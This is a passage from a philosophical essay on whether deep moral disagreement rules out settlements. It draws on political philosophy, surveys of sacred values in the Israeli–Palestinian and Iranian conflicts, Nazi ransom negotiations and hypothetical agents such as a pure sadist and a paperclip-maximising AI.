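Philosophers have recently used Fogelin's idea to explain political hostility. In *Deep disagreements and political polarization*, de Ridder (2021) considers one person who judges vaccines by systematic research and another who trusts friends' experiences and natural medicine. Neither can see the other's reasons as good, so each comes to think of the other as irrational and, if moral principles are involved, wicked.

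Almagro suspects that the hostility often comes first. In what he calls a *deep conflict*, each side has a story in which it is good and the other side is to blame for its suffering and deserves punishment. He takes an example from Amanda Ripley's book *High Conflict*, in which a divorcing woman asks for $4,000 a month and her husband shouts that it will never happen. They share standards for arguing about money, but they can't discuss it because of everything else that has gone wrong between them.

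If Almagro is right, some disputes that look like clashes of principle are cases of ill will, which makes bargaining harder. Two people with different principles may both gain from a deal, but someone who wants to punish you counts your gain as a loss. Almagro relies on examples and on other people's studies of polarisation, which make this explanation plausible but don't show how often it is true.

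Neither kind of depth prevents all cooperation. De Ridder accepts that people in a deep disagreement can "agree to disagree" and work out a practical compromise. Fogelin imagines a man who thinks it impious to conserve natural resources because Christ is about to return, and says he might still be an expert on short-term leases who is worth consulting. A conservationist might also find him a good trading partner. If the man owned a forest, he should be willing to sell the right to use it fifty years from now for almost nothing, unless he refused to take any part in conservation.

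### Hampshire's fair hearing

Hampshire was a British philosopher who had interrogated captured Nazi leaders as an intelligence officer. He came to believe that people would never agree about the good life, or even about which outcomes are just. In *Justice Is Conflict* (1999), he argued that they could still agree on how to deal with their conflicts.

1. People have different histories and imaginations, and they value what sets their own way of life apart, so reasoning won't lead them all to one idea of the good.
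2. Each person also has conflicts within, for example between ambition and love.
3. People deal with these inner conflicts by weighing the considerations on each side, a habit modelled on public debate in places such as courts and councils.
4. Everyone who deliberates therefore already knows what it is to hear both sides.
5. People who share no other idea of justice can recognise a fair hearing as fair, and can accept its result without thinking it the best one.

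Suppose the two congregations that share a church both want it at nine on Easter morning. No theology that both accept settles which of them should have it. But each could put its case to a panel, and the congregation that lost could accept the decision because the panel had listened to its case.

The argument has a gap at step 5. Korsgaard's argument has a similar gap between valuing your own humanity and valuing everyone's. A general may weigh the reasons for and against burning a city without thinking that he owes its inhabitants a hearing. A believer who is sure that scripture has answered a question may see no point in listening to the other side. Hampshire knew that some people reject fair procedures altogether, and he thought the Nazis had set out to destroy such procedures. He believed that people have good reason to share his principle, but he couldn't guarantee that they would.

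People also disagree about which procedures are fair. One village may let every adult vote, while another leaves decisions to its elders. Hampshire allowed for this by claiming only that both sides must be heard, and leaving the rest to local custom. The loser still needs a reason to accept the verdict. A fair hearing may help, because many people resent a defeat less if they were able to make their case.

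### Consensus or truce

John Rawls, an American political philosopher, hoped for more than a shared procedure. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he argues that free people will always have different religions and philosophies but can support the same principles of justice for different reasons. He calls this an *overlapping consensus*. A Christian might support freedom of worship because she thinks forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because he thinks people should run their own lives.

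Rawls contrasts this with a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it has to. The test is whether each side would still keep to the terms if its power grew. In the sixteenth century, Catholics and Protestants both thought that a ruler should uphold the true religion and suppress heresy, so where they tolerated each other, either side would have stopped if it had become strong enough.

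Fearon's declining state attacked because it couldn't trust its rival to keep a treaty once the rival became stronger. An overlapping consensus solves this problem without an enforcer. If the rival thinks the terms are right, it won't want to break them when it becomes stronger. But the declining state has to know that the rival thinks so.

Critics say Rawls expected too much agreement. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, groups him with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas because both want a rational consensus that is more than "mere agreement". She thinks that no such consensus can include everyone, and that both men neglect the passions and group loyalties that move people in politics. Rawls did limit his consensus to doctrines he considered "reasonable", roughly those whose followers will accept fair terms with others. But Mouffe also excludes people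 who reject her basic principles, so she and Rawls disagree more about what unites the people included than about who is excluded.

John Gray, a British philosopher influenced by Berlin, argues in *Two Faces of Liberalism* (2000) that clashes between values also affect liberal principles. Free speech can conflict with protection from racial abuse, for example, and reasonable people will balance them differently. He therefore recommends giving up on consensus and seeking a modus vivendi, in which different ways of life coexist on whatever terms they can all accept. He thinks nearly all of them have some interest in peace, though he doesn't claim that all do.

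Gray's peace requires less of people than Rawls's, so more people could join it. It is also more fragile, and a strong group may get terms that are harsh on a weak one, as in Tomasik's bargains. Rawls thought that a peace like Gray's might grow into his own kind. People who tolerate each other out of exhaustion may get used to it, and their grandchildren may come to think that toleration is right.

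### Do any of these arguments rule out a settlement?

Fogelin's argument is the strongest case against agreement, but it covers only some disputes and only agreement reached by reasoning. Hampshire gives good reasons to expect people to keep disagreeing, but doesn't prove that they must. Berlin shows at most that something will be lost whatever people agree on. None of the three denies that people who disagree could make a deal.

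Schmitt comes closest to denying that a settlement is possible, when he writes of an extreme case that no judge can decide. But to rule out a settlement, he would need to show that at least one group would rather fight than accept any terms the other could offer. That depends on what the particular groups want and what they would lose by fighting, so a general theory of politics cannot establish it. The theorem on strict opposition shows how strong the conditions on the groups' values would have to be for those values alone to guarantee it.

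*The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement* (Lyreskog, Wilkinson et al., 2025) describes an imaginary country, Scismoria, that comes about as close to an unresolvable value conflict as a peaceful society can. Its people are bitterly divided over a traditional practice called Treginda, which one side loves and the other finds abhorrent. No policy satisfies both sides, and having no policy would in effect either permit the practice or ban it. Each side may reject a compromise as a betrayal of its principles, and even a democratic vote wouldn't end the dispute.

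Lyreskog and colleagues observe that such disagreements usually cause less trouble where the two sides live apart. Scismoria might permit Treginda in the east and ban it in the west. Opponents would hate knowing that it went on across the border, and supporters in the west would have to travel or give it up. Both sides would think the law unjust but might still prefer it to a civil war. The compromise would fail if opponents would accept the losses of a war for a chance to end Treginda in the east, and supporters had nothing else to offer them.

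## What does the evidence show about human conflicts over values?

Researchers have asked people in real conflicts what terms they would accept. Much of this work concerns Israelis and Palestinians, many of whom say that no benefit could justify giving up a particular piece of land or a particular right. Psychologists call values held in this way *sacred*, whether or not they are religious. If any humans have values that rule out a settlement, people with sacred values seem the most likely to.

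### Adding money to a peace deal

*Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (Ginges, Atran and colleagues, 2007) reports surveys of 601 Jewish settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students in the West Bank and Gaza. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller Islamist group.

Everyone in the experiments opposed the proposed compromises, but some opposed them no matter how much their people would gain. Among the settlers, 46% thought the Jewish people must never give up any part of the Land of Israel. Among the students, 54% thought it was never acceptable to compromise over either Jerusalem or the right of Palestinian refugees to return to their former homes in Israel. About 80% of the refugees thought the same about the right of return. The researchers called these people moral absolutists.

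The researchers then randomly assigned each person to judge one of three versions of a hypothetical deal. In the first, the person's own side would make a painful compromise. In the second, it would make the same compromise but receive a material benefit. In the third, instead of that benefit, the other side would give up something it held sacred.

| Who judged it | The compromise (each deal also creates two states) | Added benefit | Added concession by the other side |
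|---|---|---|---|
| Settlers | Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no refugees | The United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years | Palestinians give up any claim to their right of return |
| Refugees | Palestinians give up their right to return to Israel | The United States and the European Union pay Palestine $1 billion a year for 100 years | Israel gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |
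| Students | Palestinians give up sovereignty over East Jerusalem | Israel pays each Palestinian family $1,000 a year for 10 years | Israel formally gives up what it believes is its sacred right to the West Bank |

The offer of money made people who weren't absolutists less angry and less supportive of violent opposition, much as an economist would expect. It made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence. Some other versions offered a life of peace and prosperity instead of money, and that backfired too.

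Concessions had the opposite effect. They roughly halved the odds that an absolutist student would express intense anger and disgust, and the odds that an absolutist refugee would report joy at hearing of a suicide attack. Among absolutist settlers, they cut the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters.

Fearon thought that states could usually settle a dispute over an indivisible prize by paying each other. But an absolutist may see the payment itself as an insult, just as the forester thought the treaty a disgrace. A large enough insult could leave no deal that both sides prefer to fighting.

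The concessions didn't seem to make people any more confident that the deal would work. This suggests that people cared about the gesture itself rather than its practical value, such as that Palestinians who renounce the right of return may be less likely to demand it later. But asking people how confident they are is a rough way to find out.

Ginges and colleagues also quote Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, who said in 2006 that if Israel apologised for what happened to the Palestinians in 1948, the two sides could talk about negotiating the right of return. They quote Isaac Ben Israel, a retired Israeli general, as saying that once Hamas had recognised Israel's right to exist as a Jewish state, "then we can deal". Both men were asking for words, which require no material sacrifice. But Ben Israel thought that refusing to recognise Israel was one of Hamas's core values, since it had endured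 an international boycott rather than grant that recognition.

The experiments measured outrage and support for violence. An absolutist who is less outraged by a deal may still reject it, so the results don't establish that the absolutists had a bargaining range. They show only that some kinds of offer move absolutists towards one and others move them away.

### Why the money offends

A few years earlier, the psychologist Philip Tetlock had studied what he calls *taboo trade-offs*, in which someone weighs a sacred value against an ordinary one. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people a story about Robert, a hospital manager. In one version, he can spend $1 million on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on equipment and salaries. In the other, he has only one liver and must choose between Johnny and another sick boy. Tetlock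 calls this second choice a *tragic trade-off*, because both options involve a sacred value. The table gives readers' average outrage at Robert on a scale from 1 to 7.

| What Robert chose | After long thought | Quickly and easily |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital's other needs over Johnny | 5.71 | 5.14 |
| Johnny over the hospital's other needs | 3.43 | 1.51 |
| The other boy over Johnny | 3.33 | 4.31 |
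| Johnny over the other boy | 3.05 | 4.43 |

Readers thought better of Robert if he agonised over a choice between two children, but worse of him if he agonised over a choice between a child and money, even if he eventually saved the child. Tetlock's explanation is that commitment to something includes refusing to compare it with money, much as Raz said of friendship.

Just reading about the taboo trade-off seemed to leave people wanting to make up for it. They were more willing to volunteer for a campaign to increase organ donation than people who read about the tragic trade-off. Tetlock and colleagues call this *moral cleansing*, but they admit that the story may simply have convinced readers that hospitals needed more organs.

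Another of their experiments suggests that people learn which trade-offs to find taboo. They asked politically active students about buying and selling things like votes, human organs and the right to adopt an orphan. Liberals, conservatives and socialists were outraged, while libertarians barely minded. The groups were small, with only 12 libertarians and 14 socialists.

Taboos also depend on how someone describes the choice. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a violation of a sacred value once somebody presents it as a routine or tragic trade-off. Ginges's third version may have worked this way, because it let people exchange one sacred thing for another instead of selling it.

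A person who rejects a deal under one description and accepts it under another doesn't have values that rule the deal out. Some psychologists have gone further and called such values "pseudosacred", meaning that people abandon them once the offer is high enough. The evidence for that came mostly from American students judging unrealistic stories. Ginges and colleagues tested people whose homes and land were at stake, and the absolutists among them didn't soften when the price went up. But they were answering a survey, and the billion dollars a year it offered was hypothetical.

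### Does the finding hold elsewhere?

Dehghani, Atran and colleagues (2010) studied a newer issue in *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program*. They asked 1,418 Iranians online about a deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their nuclear energy programmes. Some read that Iran would also receive $40 billion, and others that it would face new sanctions if it refused. About 14% thought Iran shouldn't stop its programme however great the benefits. These people approved of the deal less, and expected more public anger about it, when either the money or the threat was added. The others reacted in much the same way to every version.

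When the researchers asked a second group of 579 people about nuclear weapons, neither the money nor the threat backfired. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that Iranians connect nuclear energy more closely with national sovereignty and religion, which is how their government talked about it. But only 75 people in the second group held the weapons programme sacred, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect. The difference in the backfire effect between the two experiments wasn't statistically significant.

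Ginges, Atran and their colleague Douglas Medin worked on both the Israeli–Palestinian and the Iranian studies, so the second isn't an independent replication. The original finding would be more secure if researchers without a stake in it had replicated it.

Offering money doesn't always backfire across a whole population. In the Cyprus conflict, another long dispute over land, researchers found that offering people direct benefits such as cash increased support for a peace agreement among both Greek and Turkish Cypriots. Offers can still backfire with some people, because a payment that most people welcome may enrage a minority. A mediator who looked only at the average response would miss that minority, who are the most likely to take up arms over the deal.

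Researchers disagree about how much other people's opinions influence those with sacred values. *Sacred values in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reports that Palestinians who held the disputed issues sacred were less open to social influence than those who did not. *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, a 2019 study, found that supporters of Lashkar-et-Taiba, a militant group associated with al-Qaeda, became less willing to fight and die, even for sacred values, after learning that their peers were less willing.

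The same study scanned their brains and found less activity in an area involved in deliberate control when they made decisions about sacred values. It interpreted this as a sign that they relied less on weighing costs and benefits. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a later review, cautions that such studies recruited people for their extreme views, so the results may not apply to anyone else. Even if an absolutist follows a rule instead of weighing costs and benefits, the rule may still allow some treaty.

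### Can people share a holy place?

Compromise seems hardest when two groups want the same sacred place. Hassner (2021) writes in *What Is Sacred Space* that "sacred space and violence go hand in hand". One of his photographs shows a stone circle in Wyoming where Native American worshippers have tied prayer offerings to the surrounding ropes. A Christian visitor has put a Bible inside the circle, apparently to provoke them.

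Ron Hassner, a political scientist, argued in a 2003 article, *To Halve and to Hold*, that holy places resist division for three reasons. Believers see the site as a single whole that loses its value if divided. Its boundaries are fixed, so negotiators can't move them even a few metres. And no other place can replace it, because believers hold that God appeared or the prophet prayed there.

Stacie Goddard, another political scientist, thinks that political argument makes territory indivisible. *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* quotes her remark that conflicts such as those in Jerusalem and Kashmir are so hard to resolve that their indivisibility "appears natural". On her account, leaders claim land in terms that will win them support at home. If two rival leaders each tell their followers that God gave them the land, neither can later agree to divide it without losing those followers.

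*Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* also offers a more hopeful view than Hassner's, based on research into how people come to treat land as sacred.

The compound in Jerusalem that Jews call the Temple Mount and Muslims call the Haram al-Sharif fits parts of both accounts. It was the site of the ancient Jewish temples and now holds the Dome of the Rock and the al-Aqsa mosque. Israel captured the compound in June 1967 and could have taken full control of it, but its defence minister, Moshe Dayan, had soldiers take down an Israeli flag from the Dome of the Rock and left the daily running of the site to the *waqf*, an Islamic trust. Jews could visit but not pray there. Israel's chief rabbis told Jews not to enter at all, because nobody knew exactly where the holiest part of the temple had been and visitors might walk on it while ritually impure.

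This arrangement divided the use of the place without settling who owned it, and it worked partly because many religious Jews had a religious reason to stay away. Hassner counts it as a success and thinks only religious leaders could have supplied such a reason. So two groups may be able to live with a division of who does what at a site even if its ownership can't be divided.

Negotiators later failed to settle ownership. Bill Clinton's proposals of December 2000 would have given Palestinians sovereignty over the compound and Israel sovereignty over the adjoining Western Wall and the space that Jews hold sacred. At the Camp David talks that summer, the Palestinian leader, Yasser Arafat, had reportedly said that "a billion Muslims will never forgive me" if he didn't obtain full sovereignty in East Jerusalem. Hassner could cite this as evidence of how deeply believers care about the place,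 while Goddard could point out that Arafat was talking about his audience and said he had no mandate to compromise.

The arrangement of 1967 has never been secure. Breger (2021) describes how Hamas began firing missiles at Israel in 2021 after seeing pictures of Israeli troops entering the compound to put down demonstrations, though it had many other reasons to fight. He writes that many people on both sides think they have nothing unless they control the place absolutely. Some believe the ground stops being sacred if the other side even sets foot there. Sharing the compound would destroy what these people want, and the arrangement lasts only while they are too few or too weak to overturn it.

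### Deals that both publics would prefer

A peace deal also depends on people who are not absolutists. In *Revealing the zone of possible agreement between parties in conflict*, Cavatorta, Groom and Sher (2025) tried to measure the bargaining range between whole populations. In the spring of 2022, they surveyed representative samples of 1,197 Palestinians and 679 Israelis about eight issues, including settlements, prisoners, water and holy sites. On each issue, a deal could either keep the existing situation or change it in a specified way, which makes 2⁸ = 256 possible deals. Each person ranked eight of these deals, then placed the status quo in the ranking. The researchers used the rankings to estimate how much each public, on average, valued each change.

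The Israeli and Palestinian publics both preferred 55 of the 256 deals to the status quo. In all 55, Palestinians recognised Israel as the nation-state of the Jewish people, the change Israelis valued most. The deal with the greatest joint gains also gave everyone freedom of movement and unrestricted access to holy sites, and released some prisoners. It left settlements, borders, capitals and water unchanged.

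In the survey, Palestinians valued open access to holy sites, and Israelis on average didn't mind it. This need not contradict Breger's observation about people who want absolute control, because the survey was about who may visit and worship, not who rules. The 1967 arrangement relied on the same distinction between access and rule.

These averages don't show how much individuals differed. A quarter of Israelis preferred the status quo to every deal they saw, while 41% of Palestinians ranked it last. A deal can also be in the range on average even if many people hate it. If 60% of a public gained 3 points from a deal and the other 40% lost 4, the average would be 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 4 = 0.2, just above zero.

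Violence seems to make the range smaller. Among Israelis who had been victims of the conflict or knew one, the researchers found only 23 mutually acceptable deals, compared with 99 among other Israelis. (The paper's conclusion gives 29 instead of 23.)

Cavatorta and colleagues also assume that people can trade every issue against every other, and that a deal's value is the sum of its parts' values. Ginges's absolutists seem to break both assumptions, since they say they won't trade, and adding a benefit makes the deal worse to them. The method works best for people who have no sacred values at stake.

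The survey took place before Hamas's attack of October 2023 and the war that followed. *How Gaza Sees the 2023–2025 War* (Atran, Rodriguez-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 500 people in Gaza in January 2025. Asked which solution was both acceptable and realistic, 48% chose some form of two-state solution and 47% chose the dissolution of Israel. Before the war, a clear majority had supported two states, and only 20% a military solution that could destroy Israel.

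The question combines what people want with what they think is possible. Someone who would gladly accept two states but is sure that Israel won't might not have chosen that option. So the change could reflect despair about Israel's intentions as well as a hardening of values.

Atran and colleagues classify about a fifth of Gazans as "devoted actors". These people feel that Palestine is inseparable from who they are, hold Islamic law sacred and say they would make great sacrifices for it. Survey respondents who were prepared to sacrifice more for such values were less willing to make peace with Israel.

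Even so, 44% of those interviewed expected a long truce between the two sides, and only 7% expected more war. Between 2006 and 2013, three Hamas leaders told Atran they were open to a long truce or even peace, generally on condition that Israel withdrew to its 1967 borders and recognised the right of return. Israel was unlikely to accept the second condition, so there may have been no deal that both sides would accept, but the leaders did offer terms.

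Ramadan Shallah, the leader of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, was less flexible. *What Sustains Wars* quotes him as saying in 2009 that he would never accept the existence of Israel. He presumably meant it, but someone can refuse to accept a state's existence and still stop fighting it for ten years. We can't tell from the quotation whether he would have done so.

Values can also stop being sacred. Atran and colleagues cite Germany and Japan, where people gave up many of the values they had fought for after their countries lost the Second World War. An absolutist who sincerely refuses to compromise may therefore change later, although in both countries the change came only after a catastrophic defeat.

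### Do people still disagree once they agree on the facts?

Sacred values make some disputes harder to settle, but we can't tell from them whether the people involved have different basic values or only different beliefs. Someone who thinks God promised him a hill may have the same basic values as his neighbour and differ from her only in believing that the promise was made.

The philosopher Richard Brandt looked for a clearer case in the 1940s by studying the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He learned that Hopi children caught birds and played with them on strings. The birds often broke their legs or wings and soon died, but adults saw little wrong with this. Brandt wondered whether the Hopi thought birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, but he found no such belief. He concluded, with some hesitation, that he and the Hopi had fundamentally different attitudes to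 animals.

Michele Moody-Adams objected in *Fieldwork in Familiar Places* (1997) that nobody has ever shown a moral disagreement to be basic in this sense. An observer would have to establish that both sides understood the act in the same way, and the meaning of an act may depend on a web of beliefs that no set of interviews could uncover. Members of any culture also disagree among themselves, so a few informants can't speak for a whole people, and some Hopi parents who weren't interviewed may have objected to the game.

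John Doris and Alexandra Plakias answered in 2008 with evidence from within the United States. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied a "culture of honor" among white men in the American South, who they thought were more willing than northerners to respond to an insult with violence. In one experiment, an accomplice bumped into a student in a corridor and called him an "asshole". Cortisol, a stress hormone, rose by 79% in the southerners he insulted and by 33% in the northerners. Among students he left alone, it rose by 42% in southerners and 39% in northerners.

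Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who had killed a man in a fight. The dead man had boasted in a bar of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Employers in the South and West answered more sympathetically than those in the North, but not when the applicant had stolen cars instead.

Doris and Plakias argued that northerners and southerners have similar information about such fights and no obvious reason to be biased about a stranger's crime. If so, better reasoning probably wouldn't end the disagreement. But a rise in cortisol isn't a moral judgement. Moody-Adams could also reply that a southerner may hold the factual belief that a man who ignores one insult will soon face worse. That belief may have been true where his ancestors lived, if they kept cattle with no sheriff nearby.

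Moody-Adams's objection is hard to refute because an observer can never rule out every hidden difference in belief. But for the same reason, she can't show that such a difference always exists. The Hopi case gives some reason to think that people can agree on the facts and still disagree morally, and the southern case gives somewhat more, but neither proves it.

In both cases, people with different values managed to live with each other. Brandt didn't fight anyone over the birds, and northern and southern employers can agree on the law of homicide even though they feel differently about insults.

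### How different are people's values?

Broad comparisons of cultures tend to find that people have much in common. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies for moral judgements of seven kinds of behaviour: helping relatives, helping your group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing things fairly and respecting other people's property. In 961 of the 962 cases they found, people thought the behaviour was good. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people could admire open theft as a show of dominance.

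The seven kinds of behaviour are very general, and Rovane thinks that statements this general are too vague to guide anyone. Valuing some of these behaviours could also cause a war. If people everywhere admire courage and helping their own group, they may admire those who fight for their group. Two peoples who both respect property may each believe that the same valley was theirs first.

Surveys of people's values also show large overlaps between groups. In 2019, Paul Hanel and colleagues analysed answers from more than 86,000 people on 22 topics, including moral attitudes, human values and trust. They compared groups that differed in characteristics such as sex, income, nationality and religion. On average, the distributions of two groups' answers overlapped by more than 90%. According to the announcement of a later talk at IMT Lucca, an Italian research university, telling people about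 such similarities may make them feel more positive towards other groups.

Two groups whose answers overlap by 90% can still differ greatly in their number of extremists. Suppose a survey asks both groups how far they would go to defend their faith, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with the same spread. The curves overlap by 90% if the second group's average is a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) higher than the first's. If extremists are those who score at least three standard deviations above the first group's average, a million people from each group would include about 1,350 extremists in the first and about 3,000 in the second. The survey could correctly report that the groups were nearly identical, even though the second had more than twice as many people prepared to die for the cause.

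These surveys are good evidence that most people don't regard their neighbours' basic values as alien. They can't show whether two particular people could reach a settlement, because people who give the same answers can still be in conflict, as Francis and Charles were when both wanted Milan.

### Scott Alexander's argument

The psychiatrist and essayist Scott Alexander argued in 2018, on his blog Slate Star Codex, that political opponents exaggerate how deeply their values differ. He was answering the blogger Ozy, who thought about half of Americans were evil by Ozy's standards. Ozy still favoured compromise, because an outright war would be unpleasant for everyone.

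Alexander first argues that a difference in beliefs can look like a difference in values. He suggests, without claiming to know, that the hijackers of September 11, 2001 might have shared all his values. If he had believed that their form of Islam was literally true, that the West was destroying it and that a spectacular attack would start a worldwide uprising, he might have thought the attack was for the greater good.

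Second, Alexander argues that few people follow the principles they announce. Some Americans say the government should care about foreigners as much as citizens, but hardly any of them want to move most of the budget for poor Americans' health care to clinics in Africa. Others say the government should look after only its own people, but he heard nobody complain when it sent help to Japan after the 2011 tsunami. He thinks nearly everyone has some concern for strangers and some preference for people close to them, but that they turn one of these into a principle and dismiss the other as noise. He adds that both American parties changed their views on immigration within about ten years, as it became politically convenient.

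He does admit to one basic disagreement, with a former girlfriend who agreed with him on almost everything else. She thought it was good to bring extra happy people into existence, and he didn't. They argued about it perhaps a dozen times and came no closer to agreeing. Because he had a basic disagreement with someone that close to him, and perhaps has none with the hijackers, he doubts that basic disagreements matter as much as people suppose. Such disagreements also don't divide humanity neatly into two camps.

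His account of the hijackers defines factual belief loosely. He classes the conviction that promises of nonviolence don't work as "sort of" factual, but many people who hold it may be expressing contempt for their enemies. Even if he is right about the hijackers, a man who will kill you because of a false belief that nobody can change is as dangerous as one who will kill you because of his values.

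Alexander's point about inconsistency bears more directly on whether people can reach a compromise. Someone who cares only a little about strangers will still give up something for them, and a negotiator can use that. An agent with a single fixed goal, such as making paperclips, has no second motive to appeal to. Alexander accepts that such an agent would have no common ground with one that had a different goal, but he thinks people are rarely like that.

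## Does any known or imagined agent qualify?

If most people have several motives that a negotiator can appeal to, we are more likely to find a varelse, in the later sense, among agents with a single aim or agents whose hostility outweighs everything else they want. We can test each candidate for understanding, agreement and settlement, and ask whether its preferences are strictly opposed to ours.

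### Smallpox and the descolada

By common estimates, smallpox killed at least 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. But the virus had no beliefs or wants, so it wasn't an agent and the tests don't apply to it.

Even if we pretend that it wanted as many copies of itself as possible, its goal still wasn't the exact opposite of ours, because it infected only humans and needed living people to carry it. Natural selection sometimes pushes a virus and its host towards something that looks like a compromise. Australia released the myxoma virus in 1950 to control its rabbits. At first the virus killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected, but milder strains soon became more common because rabbits that lived longer gave mosquitoes more time to spread the infection.

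The descolada, a virus in Card's novel *Xenocide* (1991), is a harder case. It would kill humans wherever it spread, but the piggies and the rest of Lusitania's native life can't survive without it. It adapts to each drug the colonists use against it. One scientist, Quara, thinks the viruses exchange information through molecules and may be intelligent. Her sister Ela designs a harmless virus that would keep the piggies alive in its place. Some characters suspect that another species made the descolada.

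If the descolada has no mind, it is like smallpox. If it is somebody's tool, the relevant values are its makers'. If it is intelligent, it is varelse in Card's sense for now, because the humans haven't understood it. That doesn't tell us whether a settlement is possible. A virus that only wanted to survive might accept a quarantine that left it Lusitania, while one that wanted to remake every living world might not. Ela's replacement virus would save the piggies, but an intelligent descolada would presumably regard it as extermination.

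### The pure sadist

Suppose a sadist cares only about maximizing his prisoner's suffering, and the prisoner cares only about minimizing it. If both judge gambles by the average suffering, they are strictly opposed. Law professor Peter Salib uses a similar case in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (2025), an episode of the AI safety podcast AXRP. He says we should "definitely worry" about an AI that values our suffering, because we would lose whatever it gained.

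Whether a substitute would satisfy the sadist depends on exactly what he wants. If he wants to watch someone who seems to be in agony, he could hire an actor. If he wants the agony to be real, he will feel cheated when he learns the actor was pretending. Someone who enjoys pain won't satisfy him either, because he wants a victim who suffers.

Money is useful to the sadist only if it buys suffering. If his prisoner cares only about her own pain, they would both prefer a deal in which she pays for her release and he uses the money to hurt two other people. But if he is bargaining with everyone he might hurt, they have nothing to offer him, because he would use any payment to hurt some of them.

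He also has something to lose, since a town could lock him up. Suppose he would otherwise torment ten people, and an attempt to arrest him would succeed half the time. He expects five victims if he resists, so he would accept only a deal that allowed him more than five. A town that cares only about the number of victims would accept only a deal that allowed fewer than five. If the town improved its chances to 90%, both limits would fall to one, and still no deal would be better for both. He would also enjoy any injuries in the struggle.

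Real victims care about more than pain. They want to live, and the sadist also wants them alive, because the dead can't suffer. Both would rather the victim live with a little pain than die. So even a pure sadist isn't strictly opposed to an ordinary person, although the deals this shared interest allows are horrible.

People who enjoy cruelty seem to want other things too. In a 2013 experiment by Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus, people who scored high on a sadism questionnaire were willing to do a boring task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent with noise. If there is a limit to how much boredom they will accept to hurt someone, they are weighing cruelty against other things, and a large enough reward might persuade them to stop. The experiment studied mild, everyday sadism, and violent sadists might be different. But even Street's Caligula, who values torture above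 everything else, could have lesser wants that would matter once he couldn't torture anyone. The pure sadist is the clearest imaginary example of a varelse, but only if his opponents care about nothing except suffering, and there is no good evidence that anyone like him exists.

### The Nazi offers to sell lives

Movements that try to exterminate a people are the most serious human candidates. If the Nazis had wanted only to kill every Jew, no offer could have saved anyone. But Nazi officials negotiated over Jewish lives several times, as the historian Yehuda Bauer describes in *Jews for Sale?* (1994).

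Kirkus Reviews lists four efforts that Bauer discusses. The Transfer Agreement let German Jews emigrate to Palestine between 1933 and 1939 in exchange for large purchases of German goods. In 1943, Jewish leaders in Slovakia proposed the Europa Plan, which would have paid millions of dollars to stop deportations to the death camps. The third was the Joel Brand affair of 1944, and the fourth was a group of smaller, more successful ransom deals in the final months of the war.

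Brand was a leader of a Jewish relief committee in Budapest. In the spring of 1944, Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportations, sent him to the Allies with an offer. People usually remember it as a million Jews for 10,000 trucks, though Kirkus calls that inaccurate. The Allies rejected the offer, and the British arrested Brand.

The Holocaust Chronicle's *1944* calls the deal "apparently phony". The deportations continued while Brand was travelling. In less than eight weeks, trains took about 437,000 Jews from Hungary, most of them to Auschwitz. A false hope of rescue might also have made the victims easier to control. The historian Randolph Braham doubted that Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, seriously intended to release large numbers of Jews.

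Bauer thought Himmler's offer was serious. According to the Jewish Book Council's *Emissary of the Doomed*, Himmler expected Germany to lose and wanted to open peace talks without Hitler's knowledge. He promised not to use the trucks against the West, apparently hoping to split Britain and the United States from the Soviet Union. Because he believed that Jews secretly controlled the Allied governments, he thought the Allies would give a great deal in exchange for Jewish lives. From August 1944 he authorised negotiations in Switzerland and kept deportations from Budapest suspended, which is hard to explain if the offer was only a trick.

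Other evidence is harder to interpret. Himmler ordered the gas chambers at Auschwitz dismantled in November 1944, and some writers have linked this to the negotiations. The Israeli website Madan points out that by then no large Jewish community was left to deport there, and that Jewish prisoners had blown up one of the crematoria in October. Levy (1995), reviewing Bauer's book, finds him persuasive but "not wholly successful", partly because the subject is difficult and Bauer "too has an agenda".

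Even a dishonest offer would be evidence that the regime had other aims, such as dividing the Allies. But it wouldn't show that the regime was willing to spare anyone in return.

The completed deals are better evidence of that. Nearly 1,700 Jews left Budapest on a ransomed train in June 1944 and later reached Switzerland, and about 1,200 more went from the Theresienstadt camp to Switzerland in February 1945. Himmler had noted in December 1942 that Hitler allowed him to release Jews if this brought in large amounts of foreign currency. But in November 1943 the SS shot about 42,000 Jews in and around the labour camps near Lublin, many of whom were working for the German war effort. Fear of uprisings was one reason, so the massacre doesn't show that hatred alone outweighed the need for labour.

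The regime was therefore willing to sell some lives, so its preferences weren't strictly opposed to its victims'. But it could sell a few thousand people while planning to kill the rest. It is much less certain that Himmler would have stopped the killing altogether in exchange for a separate peace, or that he could have done so against Hitler's wishes.

A settlement also required someone to offer the Nazis something they wanted, and Jewish leaders had little of that. The Western Allies had trucks, but the German army would have used them against the Soviet Union, which was also an Allied power. Nobody could have made Himmler keep his word, either. For most of the victims, there may have been no possible deal, even though the regime's values left room for some.

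### An AI that wants only paperclips

A paperclip maximiser would be easy to understand, because we could predict its actions by working out what would produce the most paperclips. We probably couldn't argue it out of its goal, unless Korsgaard is right about what its own reasons commit it to. But its preferences aren't strictly opposed to ours. If it could get the same amount of iron as easily from an asteroid as from the ground under a city, it would be indifferent to a choice that matters very much to us.

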